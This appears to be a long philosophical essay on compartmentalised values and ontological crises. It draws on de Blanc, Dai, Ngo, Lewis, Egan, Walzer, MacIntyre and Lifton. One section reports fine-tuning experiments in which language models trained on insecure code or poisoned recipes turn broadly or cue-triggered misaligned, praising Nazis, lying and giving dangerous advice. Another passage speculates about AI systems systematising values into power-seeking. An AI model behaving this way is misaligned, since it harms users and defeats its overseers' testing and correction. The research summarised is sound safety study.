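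Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensations, because any new model still has to account for them. De Blanc rejects this for much the same reason that the woman can't settle for a feeling. People who build an agent want it to change the world, not just to receive a signal that the world has changed, which it might learn to tamper with.

He considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to another state, and the agent receives a sensation. A model therefore consists of a table of probabilities for each action x, written Tˣ, which gives the chance of moving from any state to any other, and a table A, which gives the chance of each sensation in each state. The old model (marked 0) and the new one (marked 1) may have different numbers of states, but they share the same actions and sensations, because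 the agent still has the same body. The method then runs as follows:

1. Look for a map φ from the new states to the old ones. The map is probabilistic, so a new state can count as one old state with probability one half and as another with probability one half.
2. Look also for a map back from the old states to the new. De Blanc writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse.
3. Check how well each model can simulate the other. Start from a new state, translate it into the old model with φ, let the old model predict what an action will do, and translate the prediction back with φ⁻¹. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and translated states should lead the agent to expect the same sensations.
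4. Add up all the mismatches and choose the pair of maps that makes the total as small as possible.
5. Give each new state the utility of the old state it maps to, or the average, weighted by probability, if it maps to several.

The quantity to minimise in the fourth step is

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when two sets of probabilities agree, and grows when the translated model gives a low probability to something the other model expects. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in front of A₀ and A₁, but the sizes of the tables rule this out and de Blanc's own description omits it.)

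De Blanc wanted the map to depend only on how the two models are built, not on the names of their states, and to be nearly exact when the models are nearly alike. He expected them to be fairly alike, since both describe the same reality.

### The corridor

In his worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to be at the right end, so that position has a utility of 1 and the others 0. Then it learns that the corridor has five positions.

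De Blanc thinks it should plainly still go to the right end. At a stretch, one might argue that it should stop one step short, in what is still the fourth position from the left. His program started from random maps and kept making small improvements until none helped. The best result of ten runs was this:

| New position | Old position it counts as | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
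| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent correctly goes to the right end. The ends match up because only one position in each model produces the sensation of being at the right end, so a map that paired that position with any other would predict the wrong sensation.

The middle of the corridor fits less well, because four positions can't match five exactly. Suppose the agent steps right from the new third position to the new fourth. In the simulation, it starts in old position 2 or 3 and moves to old position 3 or 4. Translating back gives the correct position only about 36% of the time, and the right end about half the time. These errors don't matter to an agent that cares only about the right end. If it had wanted to stand in the second of the four old positions, the new second position would have had a utility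 of 1 and the new third about a half. Those values are reasonable, but the agent could hardly have worked them out from its original goal.

De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, covers only models of this kind, and is not feasible to compute for large ones. Even in the corridor, the search found several stopping points, so a single run may settle on a poor map. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, if the two models divide time into steps of different lengths, or if the world is continuous. He also suggests finding out how humans deal with such crises.

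The corridor is a mild crisis because it still has a right end after the picture of the world changes. Suppose the woman used to believe that honest dealing pleases the ancestors and that pleased ancestors send good harvests. A map of de Blanc's kind would match the old state "the ancestors are pleased" to states of her new world that come about in the same way and lead her to expect the same sensations. A good harvest after an honest year might then count as "the ancestors are pleased", and she would end up working for harvests, which she had taken only as a sign. Even if nothing in the new world closely matched the old state, the method would still return the closest match. Demski makes a similar objection to translation in general, arguing that there may be no good translation and that an agent should then fail gracefully instead of acting on the best one available.

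### Keeping the old picture

*Ontological Crisis in Humans* (Dai, 2012) describes a robot that has no way to translate its values into a new model of the world. The robot collects loose change around a house, and its model consists of everyday objects such as coins, sofas and pets. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function is written to take a list of objects with shapes and colours, so it crashes when it receives particles instead.

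Our everyday picture of the world is much like the robot's. It contains oneself, other people and inert matter, and it treats pain as a sort of label attached to a person, which physics doesn't have. Dai argues that to confront the crisis fully, we would have to rebuild our picture out of physics and translate our values to match. In practice we keep the old picture and values, and use the new physics only in limited circumstances where it improves our predictions. An anaesthetist uses chemistry to work out the dose, then goes back to the everyday picture to worry about whether the patient is in pain. Dai thinks this is rather clever, because it spares us from deciding which movements of particles amount to pain.

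If the two pictures really conflict, this is compartmentalisation, and nearly everyone who has studied some science does it. Several commenters on the post doubted that the pictures conflict. One said that learning apples are made of atoms had never made it difficult to eat them. Another argued that values about everyday things already concern the physical world. One process leads from the world to our picture of it and another from the picture to a value judgement, so joining the two lets us value physical states without translating anything. The robot would have kept working if the prankster had left in the part that recognises coins. A third commenter thought it a far harder problem for a thing to be unreal than to be made of something else, which would threaten values about the ancestors but not values about pain.

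This seems right about apples, and about most pain. It helps less when the everyday picture doesn't settle whether the label applies. When someone asked for a present-day example of serious trouble, the reply was to ask when a fetus or a baby can feel pain, and whether animals can. The angler faced this problem when he read about nerve endings in fish. He could see when his brother was hurting but not whether a trout was, so he had to work out which physical facts his concern about suffering depended on.

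Dai grants that keeping the old picture works in ordinary life but doubts that it would still work in a future where people can copy their minds or merge them with others. Someone who puts herself first, for example, would have to decide which of a thousand copies to favour. Dai also leaves open whether a better approach exists. Our everyday picture of the world evolved piecemeal, so there may be no principled way to translate values that depend on it into a new one. Dai treats nihilism as a possible outcome that deserves more attention than it gets.

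*Ah Motiva 2* (2025) gives another reason for doubt, which is that a human value is not a single concept, plan or part of the brain that someone could remove and adapt. In its example, old friends meet and their warmth returns, but it may soon fade without restoring their old way of being together. The woman's reverence for her ancestors likewise consists partly of songs, meals and the way she lowers her voice near the graves. She could find a good replacement for the word "ancestors" and still lose most of what she had valued.

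The LessWrong wiki's example of an ontological crisis in humans is a believer's loss of faith in God. Dai doubts that this is a severe case, if it is one at all, because a world of gods, people and matter differs little from the same world without the gods. The woman's crisis would then be mild too, since she has only stopped believing in one kind of thing. A commenter objected that someone might have ranked God's displeasure above every other evil. If that person lost faith, he would be guided only by considerations he had always been able to ignore. The reply was that hardly anyone ranks evils this way, since religious people often break what they believe to be God's commands.

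Dai measures a crisis by how much of the picture of the world has changed. For the woman, it matters more how many of her values depended on the part that is gone, and she may misjudge this. She may find that she loved her brothers all along and did not need the ancestors as a reason, just as the supporters of capital punishment who cited deterrence did not need that reason.

### Ngo on simpler and broader values

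So far the woman has been trying to preserve what she had. She might instead use the crisis to reorganise it through what Richard Ngo calls value systematisation, a move to simpler and broader values. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) compares this to how beliefs change in science, where Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. A new theory has to be simple and fit the data, but there are no data for a new value to fit, so Ngo replaces that requirement with what he calls conservatism, which means preserving the values and goals one already has. The more someone cares about simplicity, the more of her old values she will be willing to change.

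The woman might notice that honesty, hard work and care for her brothers are all ways of looking after people who depend on her, and adopt looking after such people as her value. This value is simple, and she can use it to decide what to do when a neighbour's orphaned child needs a home, a case her ancestors never covered. But it leaves out the rites for the dead, because the dead no longer depend on anyone. Her reasoning resembles the search for reflective equilibrium, except that Ngo treats simplicity as an aim that people can care about more or less.

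Utilitarianism is Ngo's clearest example, and an extreme one. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare. They get clear answers to questions their earlier views left open, but they also have to accept some conclusions that most people find very hard to accept. Someone who once valued honesty for its own sake may decide that it matters only for its effects, and begin to lie whenever lying is useful. Ngo thinks utilitarianism appeals mainly to people who care about simplicity far more than conservatism. More moderate examples are widening concern from family to strangers, or gathering many separate worries about rivers and forests into an identity as an environmentalist. He adds that people have a strong urge to systematise their morals but almost none to systematise their taste in food.

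Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls concretisation. Someone who cares about friendship may gradually come to care mainly about three particular friends. The two processes can work together. If all of an agent's values but one fall under a single simple value, the one left over looks disproportionately complicated, and dropping it would greatly simplify the agent's values. The woman would be at risk of dropping the rites for the dead for this reason, even though nothing she has learned about the living counts against them.

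### Why an agent would give up X, Y and Z for W

A commenter on Ngo's post could not see why an agent would replace its values with a simpler one that covers them. If the agent values X, Y and Z for their own sake, the commenter argued, it will still care about them after finding a simpler value, W, that covers all three. It might use W as a quick guide when short of time, but it would keep checking that pursuing W still achieved X, Y and Z. For example, an agent that loves Alice and Bob may find that the best way to help them is to improve the whole economy, but it would still be doing so for their sake. The commenter conceded that humans do drift from the old values to the new one, and attributed this to our forgetting which of them we wanted for its own sake.

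Ngo replied that the objection assumes X, Y and Z were clear to begin with, whereas values that nobody has systematised are often "underdefined". Before Darwin, people had a notion that living things are well fitted to their surroundings, but it was mixed up with their theology. Those who took up Darwin's notion of fitness still remembered the old one but had realised that it didn't quite make sense. Many people's moral rules are in a similar state. They think it right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from a group of people towards one person, and wrong to push someone onto the tracks to save the group, yet they also think that using a lever instead of one's hands makes no moral difference. They can keep all these views, but then they have no procedure for cases where the views conflict.

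The commenter answered that people who live by rules do still act, so one could describe each rule as a score and suppose that they choose whatever gets the highest total. Ngo called this plainly wrong, since the point of their outlook is to refuse to add things up that way. Someone else suggested that they could resolve each clash by adding an exception, such as "in this situation, the first rule wins", and compared this to how a chess player's rules become more detailed and gain exceptions with experience. This is close to Richardson's proposal to specify norms.

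Ngo is probably right that most people's values have gaps, but a long list of exceptions can fill those gaps as well as a single broad value can. To prefer W, an agent must also want to avoid complexity, perhaps because its memory is limited, because it has to explain itself to others, or because it keeps meeting cases for which it has no exception yet. The last of these happens in an ontological crisis. The commenter's agent can always check that the economy is still helping Alice and Bob, but the woman can't check anything against her ancestors, and her old rules never covered a world without them. Ngo's answer is therefore more convincing for her than for an agent whose picture of the world has stayed the same.

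Ngo's own concern is artificial intelligence. He expects highly capable systems to pick up a mixture of values in training, including obedience and honesty, but also curiosity, a liking for more tools and resources, and a wish to appear trustworthy. He thinks they would behave acceptably at first, but worries that a system might later systematise curiosity and the gathering of resources into the goal of gaining power over the world. It might also arrive at a welcome value, such as benevolence towards other agents. He suspects that such systems will systematise their values less than people do, and agrees that his whole account is very speculative.

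### Traits trained into language models

Experiments on language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, bear on the narrower question of whether a trait that a model acquires in one setting spreads to others. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small set of examples) to write computer code with security holes without mentioning them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found it under a wide range of conditions, including in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards instead of examples.

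One explanation is that the model treats the narrow lesson as an instance of a broader character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that bad training data from four unrelated fields all act on the same small part of the model's internal representations, which existed before the fine-tuning. When the researchers blocked that part throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added it to a model with no bad training, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. This looks a little like systematisation, though the broad pattern already existed and the narrow training only activated it.

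Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They asked fine-tuned models 822 questions, across twelve combinations of model and training data, and measured how far each question was from the training data in the original model's internal representations. The further away the question was, the less evil the answers were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. When a model was told to play an evil character, its answers did not become less evil with distance. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping the same content, cut the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that misalignment spreads broadly but unevenly, and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning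 predicts where it will be worst.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since several kinds of training can produce the same pattern even if it weakens with distance. But Li and colleagues also found evidence against a single disposition behind every case when they compared the internal direction associated with misalignment in models trained on different data. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77, where 1 is identical), while those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).

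A trait can also appear only in some settings. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on recipes, of which 20% were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of ordinary questions. When the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. They also trained the model on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, less than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. With only 20% insecure code, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned if the instructions asked for a format resembling the training code.

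In behavioural terms, this is compartmentalisation that persists through ordinary testing but breaks down when a cue is present. The experiments don't establish that the model has conflicting values, because they measure how often it gives bad answers, not whether it cares about anything for its own sake. The results can also depend on small details of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once. Most of this effect came from a difference in answer length, and once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly train the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

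Developers' attempts to remove the trait after it appears have often only confined it to certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation, but cues related to code still brought the misbehaviour back. Another technique, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the bad examples, so that the model links the behaviour to the instruction. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that a model trained this way on insecure code rarely showed the trait by default. The trait came out easily when the model was told "You are evil", and to some extent when it was told that it writes secure code. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, inoculation left less of the trait behind when the training examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning, but some always remained.

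## The case for separate compartments

Developers who try to remove a model's bad behaviour but only confine it to certain contexts count this as a failure. For people, however, there are two different arguments that keeping values separate can be good. The first is that people cannot consider everything in their minds each time they make a decision. The second is that some social roles work only if the people in them set aside part of what they care about.

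### Lewis's map of Princeton

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalls that for some time he believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. The three beliefs could not all be true, because even if the street and the railway each strayed 20 degrees towards the other, they would still be 50 degrees apart.

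In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so if Lewis had believed all three things together, he would have been committed to believing every claim. He explains that he wasn't because his beliefs formed overlapping fragments, which he used in different situations. One fragment contained the belief about the street, another contained the belief about the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent, and he never reasoned from both at once. On his account, a person believes a claim if it is true according to at least one fragment, so he believed each of the three claims but not their conjunction.

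Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how a man with inconsistent beliefs about the layout of Princeton would behave. If someone on Nassau Street asks him which way is north, he points across the street. If someone on the train asks, he points along the track. He acts as if he had two maps and looked at one at a time. Saying that he has a single, inconsistent picture of the town doesn't help explain this, because he never acts as if he thinks Princeton is geometrically impossible, for example by picking directions at random or studying exotic geometries.

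Sommer and Lombrozo's *Do Whales Have Hair?* reports two preregistered experiments, with 500 and 274 participants, in which some participants, like Lewis, held inconsistent beliefs at the same time. For example, someone may be sure that whales are mammals and that mammals have hair, but still say that whales have none. Such answers show that the inconsistency exists, but not that anything in the mind keeps the beliefs apart.

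Lewis's arrangement lasted only until he considered the fragments together. He then concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

### Information for some purposes only

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, offer a precise way to describe such a mind. In the early 1980s, hackers prized telephone directories sorted by number, which let them look up the name of a person they were about to swindle. An ordinary directory contained the same listings, but finding a name from a number would have meant reading hundreds of pages. Memory can work the same way. Elga and Rayo's character Jack says at once that Beatrice Ogden is the person in 23-H when asked how he knows her, but he cannot answer when asked who lives in 23-H.

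Elga and Rayo use an access table. Each row names a situation in which a person has to choose what to do, and lists the information he can use there straight away. Anyone who also knows his desires can then predict what he will do in each situation. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless one. A second witness picks out beardless men and describes bearded ones. Both are confused about the beard, but they will behave differently at the next line-up, so it isn't enough to say that they are confused.

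An access table for the angler might look like this:

| Situation | What he can use about trout |
|---|---|
| Reading a petition at home | They probably feel pain |
| Playing a fish on Saturday | Where they lie and which fly they will take |
| A child asks whether the hook hurts | They probably feel pain |

The child gives him no new information, but makes what he already knows available for a new purpose. Elga and Rayo compare this to working out whether any English word ends in "mt". Anyone who can spell "dreamt" already has the answer, but most people need a while to find it.

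### Keeping an error from spreading

So far this only describes fragmented minds. Egan argued in *Seeing and believing* (2008) that fragmentation is more than a makeshift for creatures with limited minds, because there are good reasons to be fragmented however much processing power we have.

People automatically form some beliefs from what they see and hear, and some of these are false. Suppose a man half-hears his manager through a wall and immediately believes that he is about to lose his job. If his beliefs were fully integrated, he would at once combine the new one with the rest, infer that he could not pay his mortgage, that last month's praise was a lie, and that his friend in personnel had betrayed him, and act on all of it. If his beliefs are instead held in separate fragments and the false one enters only one of them, it may spoil his evening, but his well-founded belief that the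 job is safe survives in another, and in the morning he pays for the family holiday as planned. More processing power would not help the man with integrated beliefs, because he would only reach the false conclusions faster.

Egan also discusses beliefs that are hard to refute but impossible to live by. For example, a philosophy seminar might convince a student that nothing causes anything, but that belief won't help her play billiards. It may be rational for her to argue from it in the seminar and rely on her ordinary beliefs when she plays. This is close to what the legal scholar Dan Kahan calls cognitive dualism.

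Barriers that stop errors from spreading between compartments can also keep out corrections. Egan acknowledges that new evidence often reaches only some fragments, and that people often keep a conclusion after learning that the evidence for it was bad, as in the experiments with false feedback. If the manager says the next day that the job is safe, the man may stop worrying about his mortgage but still avoid his friend in personnel. It also matters where the divisions fall. Someone driving around Baltimore doesn't need his beliefs about New Brunswick, and he is in difficulty if they are the only ones that come to mind. Egan shows that a fragmented mind can do better than a unified one, but he leaves open how often our minds are divided in the right places.

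### The cost of checking

Philosophers usually imagine a rational agent who has all her beliefs at hand. In *Rationality and the structure of human memory*, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak (1983) replaced this with a more realistic model in which most beliefs are in storage and only a few are active at once. To find anything quickly, a person has to keep related beliefs together, so she will seldom consider beliefs from different compartments together. As a result, some inconsistencies will remain and she will make some dangerous oversights. In one of Cherniak's examples, a man who knows that a naked flame ignites petrol strikes a match to see whether his tank is empty. Cherniak asked only for minimal rationality, which requires an agent to draw some, but not all, of the inferences open to her and to remove some, but not all, of her inconsistencies.

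In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Cherniak estimated how much computation complete consistency would require. One way to test a set of beliefs is to write out a truth table, with a row for every combination of true and false, and look for a row in which all the beliefs are true. With *n* independent propositions, the table has 2ⁿ rows. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton (roughly 6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds) and runs for twenty billion years (about 6 × 10¹⁷ seconds), which was then an estimate of the age of the universe. It would check about 10⁴¹ rows. The table for only 138 propositions has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ rows, so the computer would get through about a third of it.

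The figure is less decisive than it looks, because writing out the whole table is one of the slowest ways to find a contradiction. Practical programs solve many problems with thousands of propositions by ruling out whole blocks of rows at once. The general problem is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that if it had a method whose running time grew only as a fixed power of the problem's size, a great many other hard problems would too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the nonexistence of such a method as a famous conjecture, which nobody has proved.

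Cherniak does not really need the conjecture, because a person about to cross a road has no time to compare even a few dozen beliefs. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, goes further, arguing that it is generally better to draw on an inconsistent set of beliefs than to force the whole system to be consistent. But time pressure mostly excuses inconsistencies that a person has not found or has not had time to resolve. Rayo and Elga, in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, treat what to think about next as a choice with advantages and disadvantages, and conclude that rational people will often have to think in ways that make their minds more unified. The angler could think about trout on the drive to the river, and the only drawback would be losing his good mood.

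### Whether fragments explain anything

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby doubts that fragments exist. Psychologists divide memory into systems, one of which seems to deal with animals and another with tools. But a picture of an octopus may remind someone of what she knows about octopuses and leave her beliefs about spiders dormant, although the same system holds both. Which memories come back depends heavily on cues, so fragments would have to cut across these systems.

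Norby argues that the theory is empty if "fragment" is only a convenient name for beliefs that become active together, as a defender can say it is. On that reading, a person acts on a belief when its fragment is active, but a fragment's being active just means that the person acts on the beliefs in it. If psychologists discover which circumstances activate which beliefs, that discovery explains the person's behaviour, and fragments add nothing to the explanation.

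The defender might make the weaker claim that anyone who believes something will act on it in some circumstances. Norby thinks this standard would count too much as belief. Suppose a woman says that the man with the gold tooth stole her hat. Her friend knows the tooth wasn't gold but talks as though it were, to keep the conversation moving. The friend acts in some circumstances as if the tooth were gold, without believing it. Values raise a similar difficulty. A man whose concern for animals lies dormant on Saturdays may be hard to tell from one who goes along with the petitions on Wednesdays only because his colleagues bring them round.

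Egan accepts that the threat of triviality is serious and calls for limits on how finely a theorist may divide up situations. Elga and Rayo propose that the rows of a table should be fine enough to account for what the person does but coarse enough to describe it systematically. They make no claim about the mechanisms in the head. This seems a reasonable standard for a model. A table drawn up last month can be wrong about what the witness does at the next line-up, so it does more than restate what she did. However, the standard gives up any claim that the mind really has parts with definite boundaries.

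Recent critics object instead that the theory still credits ordinary people with far more knowledge than they have. Lewis was inclined to think that each fragment obeys classical logic in full, which would mean that a person believes everything that follows from anything in the fragment, including theorems that no mathematician has found. Daniel Hoek's chapter in *Unstructured Content*, edited by van Elswyk, Kirk-Giannini and colleagues (2024), treats each belief as the answer to a question. On this view, a minimally rational person has to avoid blatant contradictions and accept the consequences that answer part of the same question, but no more. The preface paradox concerns an author who believes every sentence in her book but also reasonably believes that it contains a mistake. *Fragmentation and the preface paradox* (2025) keeps a requirement of consistency but rejects the assumption that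 everything a person believes belongs to one picture.

### From beliefs to values

All these arguments concern beliefs. Egan mentions desires only to set them aside as "a different can of worms".

The angler may not need divided values. The rows of his access table differ only in what information about trout he can use. He might care about animals all Saturday, and would wade in to save a drowning dog, yet fish happily because the trout's pain does not come to mind. If so, the child's question should be enough to trouble him. If his values were divided, he could think about the pain while playing the fish and not be troubled by it, though the same thought would trouble him at home. Reminding him of the pain would then change nothing, and someone would have to get him to look at the fish as he looks at a caged hen.

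Egan's argument applies best to values that are new and untested. Suppose a young man comes home from a weekend course convinced that personal ambition is the only honest motive. If this conviction took over his whole life at once, he would soon stop visiting his grandmother. If it affects only how he talks in the pub, he will keep visiting her while it wears off. But it is harder to identify a mistaken value than a mistaken belief. A salesman who lies only at work does less harm than one who also lies at home, but the separation that protects his marriage from his lying also stops his honesty at home from changing how he sells.

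When Lewis's fragments met, he could have checked a street plan of Princeton to find out what to believe. The angler has nothing like that to consult if his values meet, so he has a motive for keeping them apart that Lewis never had. Cherniak's argument does little to excuse him, because he has only two values to compare. Finding out where values clash can take real work, and the councillor with the eagles and the turbines needed a survey to do it, but the angler has already done his reading.

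People can approve of having divided minds in general, just as they can accept that each eye has a blind spot. But they might not approve of a particular division if somebody pointed it out.

### Spheres and roles

The political philosopher Michael Walzer defended separation as an achievement. In *Liberalism and the Art of Separation* (1984), he described liberals as people who build walls, such as those between church and state or between public office and family property, and argued that each wall creates a liberty. When priests cannot call on the police, people can worship as they like or not at all. Stephen Jay Gould drew a similar line between two kinds of inquiry when he proposed that science and religion have separate domains.

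Walzer had given the underlying reason in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), which argues that different goods, such as money, office, medical care and honour, should be distributed on different grounds. Office should go to the qualified and medical care to the sick. Some people will always have more money than others, but Walzer minded this less than their using it to buy other goods, as when a rich man buys a verdict or a university place for his son.

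These walls separate institutions rather than the values within a person's mind. A woman can draw on all her values when deciding that money should not buy verdicts, and those values may fit together rather well. But people living with such walls have to set aside in one setting what matters to them in another. A housing officer whose sister is on the waiting list, for example, has to treat her like anyone else on it.

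Susan Moller Okin objected in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989) that a wall around the family can shelter injustice. A wife who does most of the unpaid work at home has less time and earning power, and therefore less influence everywhere else. Walzer himself worried that a wall around the market lets owners govern employees as if a large firm were a private household. Nobody can decide where such walls should stand using only one sphere's standards.

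Some professionals have a duty to set their personal values aside. A defence lawyer may have to cross-examine a truthful witness so hard that the jury doubts her, which the lawyer would think shameful outside work. The usual justification is that courts protect accused people better when each side has someone whose job is to argue for it and a judge keeps order. If lawyers defended only the clients they believed, they would in effect be trying suspects themselves, without a jury. In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), the legal philosopher David Luban argued that a lawyer who relies on this justification must show that the duty requires the act, that the role requires the duty, that the institution requires the role, and that the institution does enough good to be worth having. Luban thought the argument much stronger for a lawyer defending a poor man against the state than for one helping a corporation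 obstruct a lawsuit with paperwork.

Even a lawyer who sets aside her personal values at work will face conflicts among her professional duties. Wendel, in *Value Pluralism in Legal Ethics* (2000), points out that lawyers owe loyalty to clients, service to the court and restraint towards third parties. The American bar's model rules call these responsibilities "usually harmonious", but Wendel thinks that they sometimes conflict and that no impersonal standard can always rank them. The profession admires both John W. Davis, who defended property and established institutions, and Clarence Darrow, who fought corporations and the government. Where such traditions disagree, Wendel lets the lawyer's own character and history decide. A lawyer who has spent twenty years in Darrow's tradition may not be free to take a case that a colleague could take with a clear conscience. Wendel therefore gives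 personal values a part in the lawyer's role, but only in choosing among options that some tradition of the profession recognises.

### The railway supervisor

MacIntyre's character J, who supervises railway traffic, has kept his roles perfectly separate. When he was new to the job, he was curious about what the trains carried, but his superiors taught him that this was not his concern and that he should make sure they ran on time. He learned this so thoroughly that he stopped noticing the freight. Later the trains took Jews to extermination camps. When people question him afterwards, J says that he did not know, that it was not for someone in his role to know, and that he did his duty. MacIntyre supposes that he is sincere.

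J did nothing wrong by any standard he had learned, so to hold him responsible, MacIntyre has to say what those standards left out. He argues that moral agents must understand themselves as more than the sum of their roles, and must be able to judge the standards of each role from outside it. People can learn to do this only with others, in what Rozuel (2011), in *The Moral Threat of Compartmentalization*, follows MacIntyre in calling "milieus", where they can question standards that everyone around them takes for granted. A society like J's offers few such places. Even so, MacIntyre thinks that keeping one's roles so separate takes active refusals and denials, because a man in J's position has to keep turning away from questions that would otherwise occur to him. For MacIntyre, this makes him a co-author of his situation, and his ignorance does not excuse him because it is partly his own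 doing.

MacIntyre had seen a milder version of this in the 1970s, as a minor participant in a study of the American power industry. Executives gave somewhat different answers to essentially the same question, depending on whether they thought they were answering as executives, parents or concerned citizens.

MacIntyre can seem hard on J, though his argument requires J to bear only some of the guilt. After twenty years, J may turn away from a question out of habit, without effort or noticing, and if his society really had removed every setting in which he could have raised it, he seems less guilty than the minister who ordered the trains. But a traffic supervisor would also have seen full trains go repeatedly to the same few stations and come back empty, because he would have needed to know that for the timetable.

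### From the office to Auschwitz

Rozuel finds J's habits in ordinary businesses. Dennis Gioia joined Ford as a critical young graduate who hoped to change how business was done, and ended up helping to decide which faulty cars to recall. He later wrote that he had worked from mental scripts, which picked out familiar patterns of faults and left little room for emotion. Pictures of a burnt-out car distressed him enough that he called a meeting about recalling the Pinto. But he and his colleagues looked at the case through the usual scripts and failed to recognise the problem.

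Rozuel also interviewed twenty-five managers in France and Britain. Amy, who worked for a direct marketing company, had a client that lent money at very high interest rates to people with poor credit. She called its schemes hardly moral and said she would probably refuse the work. But she also said that it didn't matter much to her because she was so far removed from the borrowers, and that they should work harder. She then acknowledged that some of them could not live on their wages, but added that they were grown-ups.

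Gioia fits the idea of compartmentalisation better than Amy does. He brought his alarm to the meeting, but it had no part in how the meeting made decisions. Amy expresses both sympathy and business sense within a few sentences and argues herself out of the sympathy, which looks more like making excuses. The interview may have brought together thoughts she normally kept apart. Memoirs and selected interviews can show how a division works from the inside, but not how often it leads to harm, because they leave out the many managers who keep work and home separate and behave well in both.

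People who use their role as an excuse often say that they had no choice. Rozuel replies, citing Flores and Johnson, that employees choose to join an organisation, usually profit from what it does, and can always resign. That is fair to Amy, though resigning is far harder for some people than for others. Rozuel's own remedy is to recover the whole self that Carl Jung believed lies beneath our social masks. The criticism doesn't depend on this remedy, because an engineer can notice that a car catches fire without first recovering a whole self.

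The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied an extreme case of compartmentalising in *The Nazi Doctors* (1986), for which he interviewed former Nazi doctors and Auschwitz survivors who had worked on the camp's medical blocks. SS doctors met the trains and decided which new arrivals would work and which would go straight to the gas chambers. Some of the same men were affectionate fathers on leave and still thought of themselves as healers. Lifton called this "doubling", the formation of a second self that functions as if it were the whole person. The Auschwitz self did the killing, drank with colleagues and adopted the camp's standards, while the earlier self let the doctor keep believing that he was decent. According to Lifton, newcomers who were horrified by their first selections often adjusted within weeks, helped by older colleagues and heavy drinking.

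Lifton did not think doubling excused the doctors, and he held each one responsible for both selves. His evidence calls for caution, because he was talking decades later to men who had strong motives to present the husband and father as their real self. Some doctors may also have had less to keep apart than the theory supposes. Lifton describes a Nazi vision of medicine in which killing Jews healed the race. A doctor who fully believed this had reconciled his work with his calling, but that did not help the people he selected.

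### Partitions one can inspect

A defender of roles can accept what these writers say about J and the doctors and still approve of the housing officer. Like the referee who supports one of the two clubs, the officer can explain to anyone why she sets her loyalty aside, including her sister and the stranger next on the list. If she heard that her sister was sleeping in a car with a baby, she could report the change and hand the file to a colleague. J's partition prevents inspection because he follows a rule against looking at the one thing that would show him whether to keep following it.

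This reply needs some care, because J's rule was once quite sensible. A railway has good reasons to tell its supervisors to ignore what is in the wagons, since checking would cause delays and intrude on other people's business. J could have explained this to anyone. But the explanation was good only while the trains carried coal and holidaymakers, and he had agreed not to find out whether they still did. A partition can therefore lose its justification without the person behind it noticing. To guard against this, that person needs some way for bad news to get through, such as an inspector or a colleague who is free to ask awkward questions. The defence lawyer has this safeguard because a judge and an opponent are in the same room.

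Being able to inspect and explain a partition is still not enough. An SS doctor who believed that he was healing the race could have explained his work fluently, but he could not have justified it to the people arriving at the camp. It seems right to require reasons that one could honestly offer to the people the partition harms. This will not end every dispute, since the victim of a crime may never accept even good reasons for defending the man who committed it.

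The angler cannot give reasons to a trout, but he can ask what he would say to the people who sign petitions with him. He avoids thinking about the hook on Saturdays because it would spoil his day, so the separation protects only him. A surgeon who avoids thinking about her patient's children while she operates does it to keep her hand steady, and the patient would want her to.

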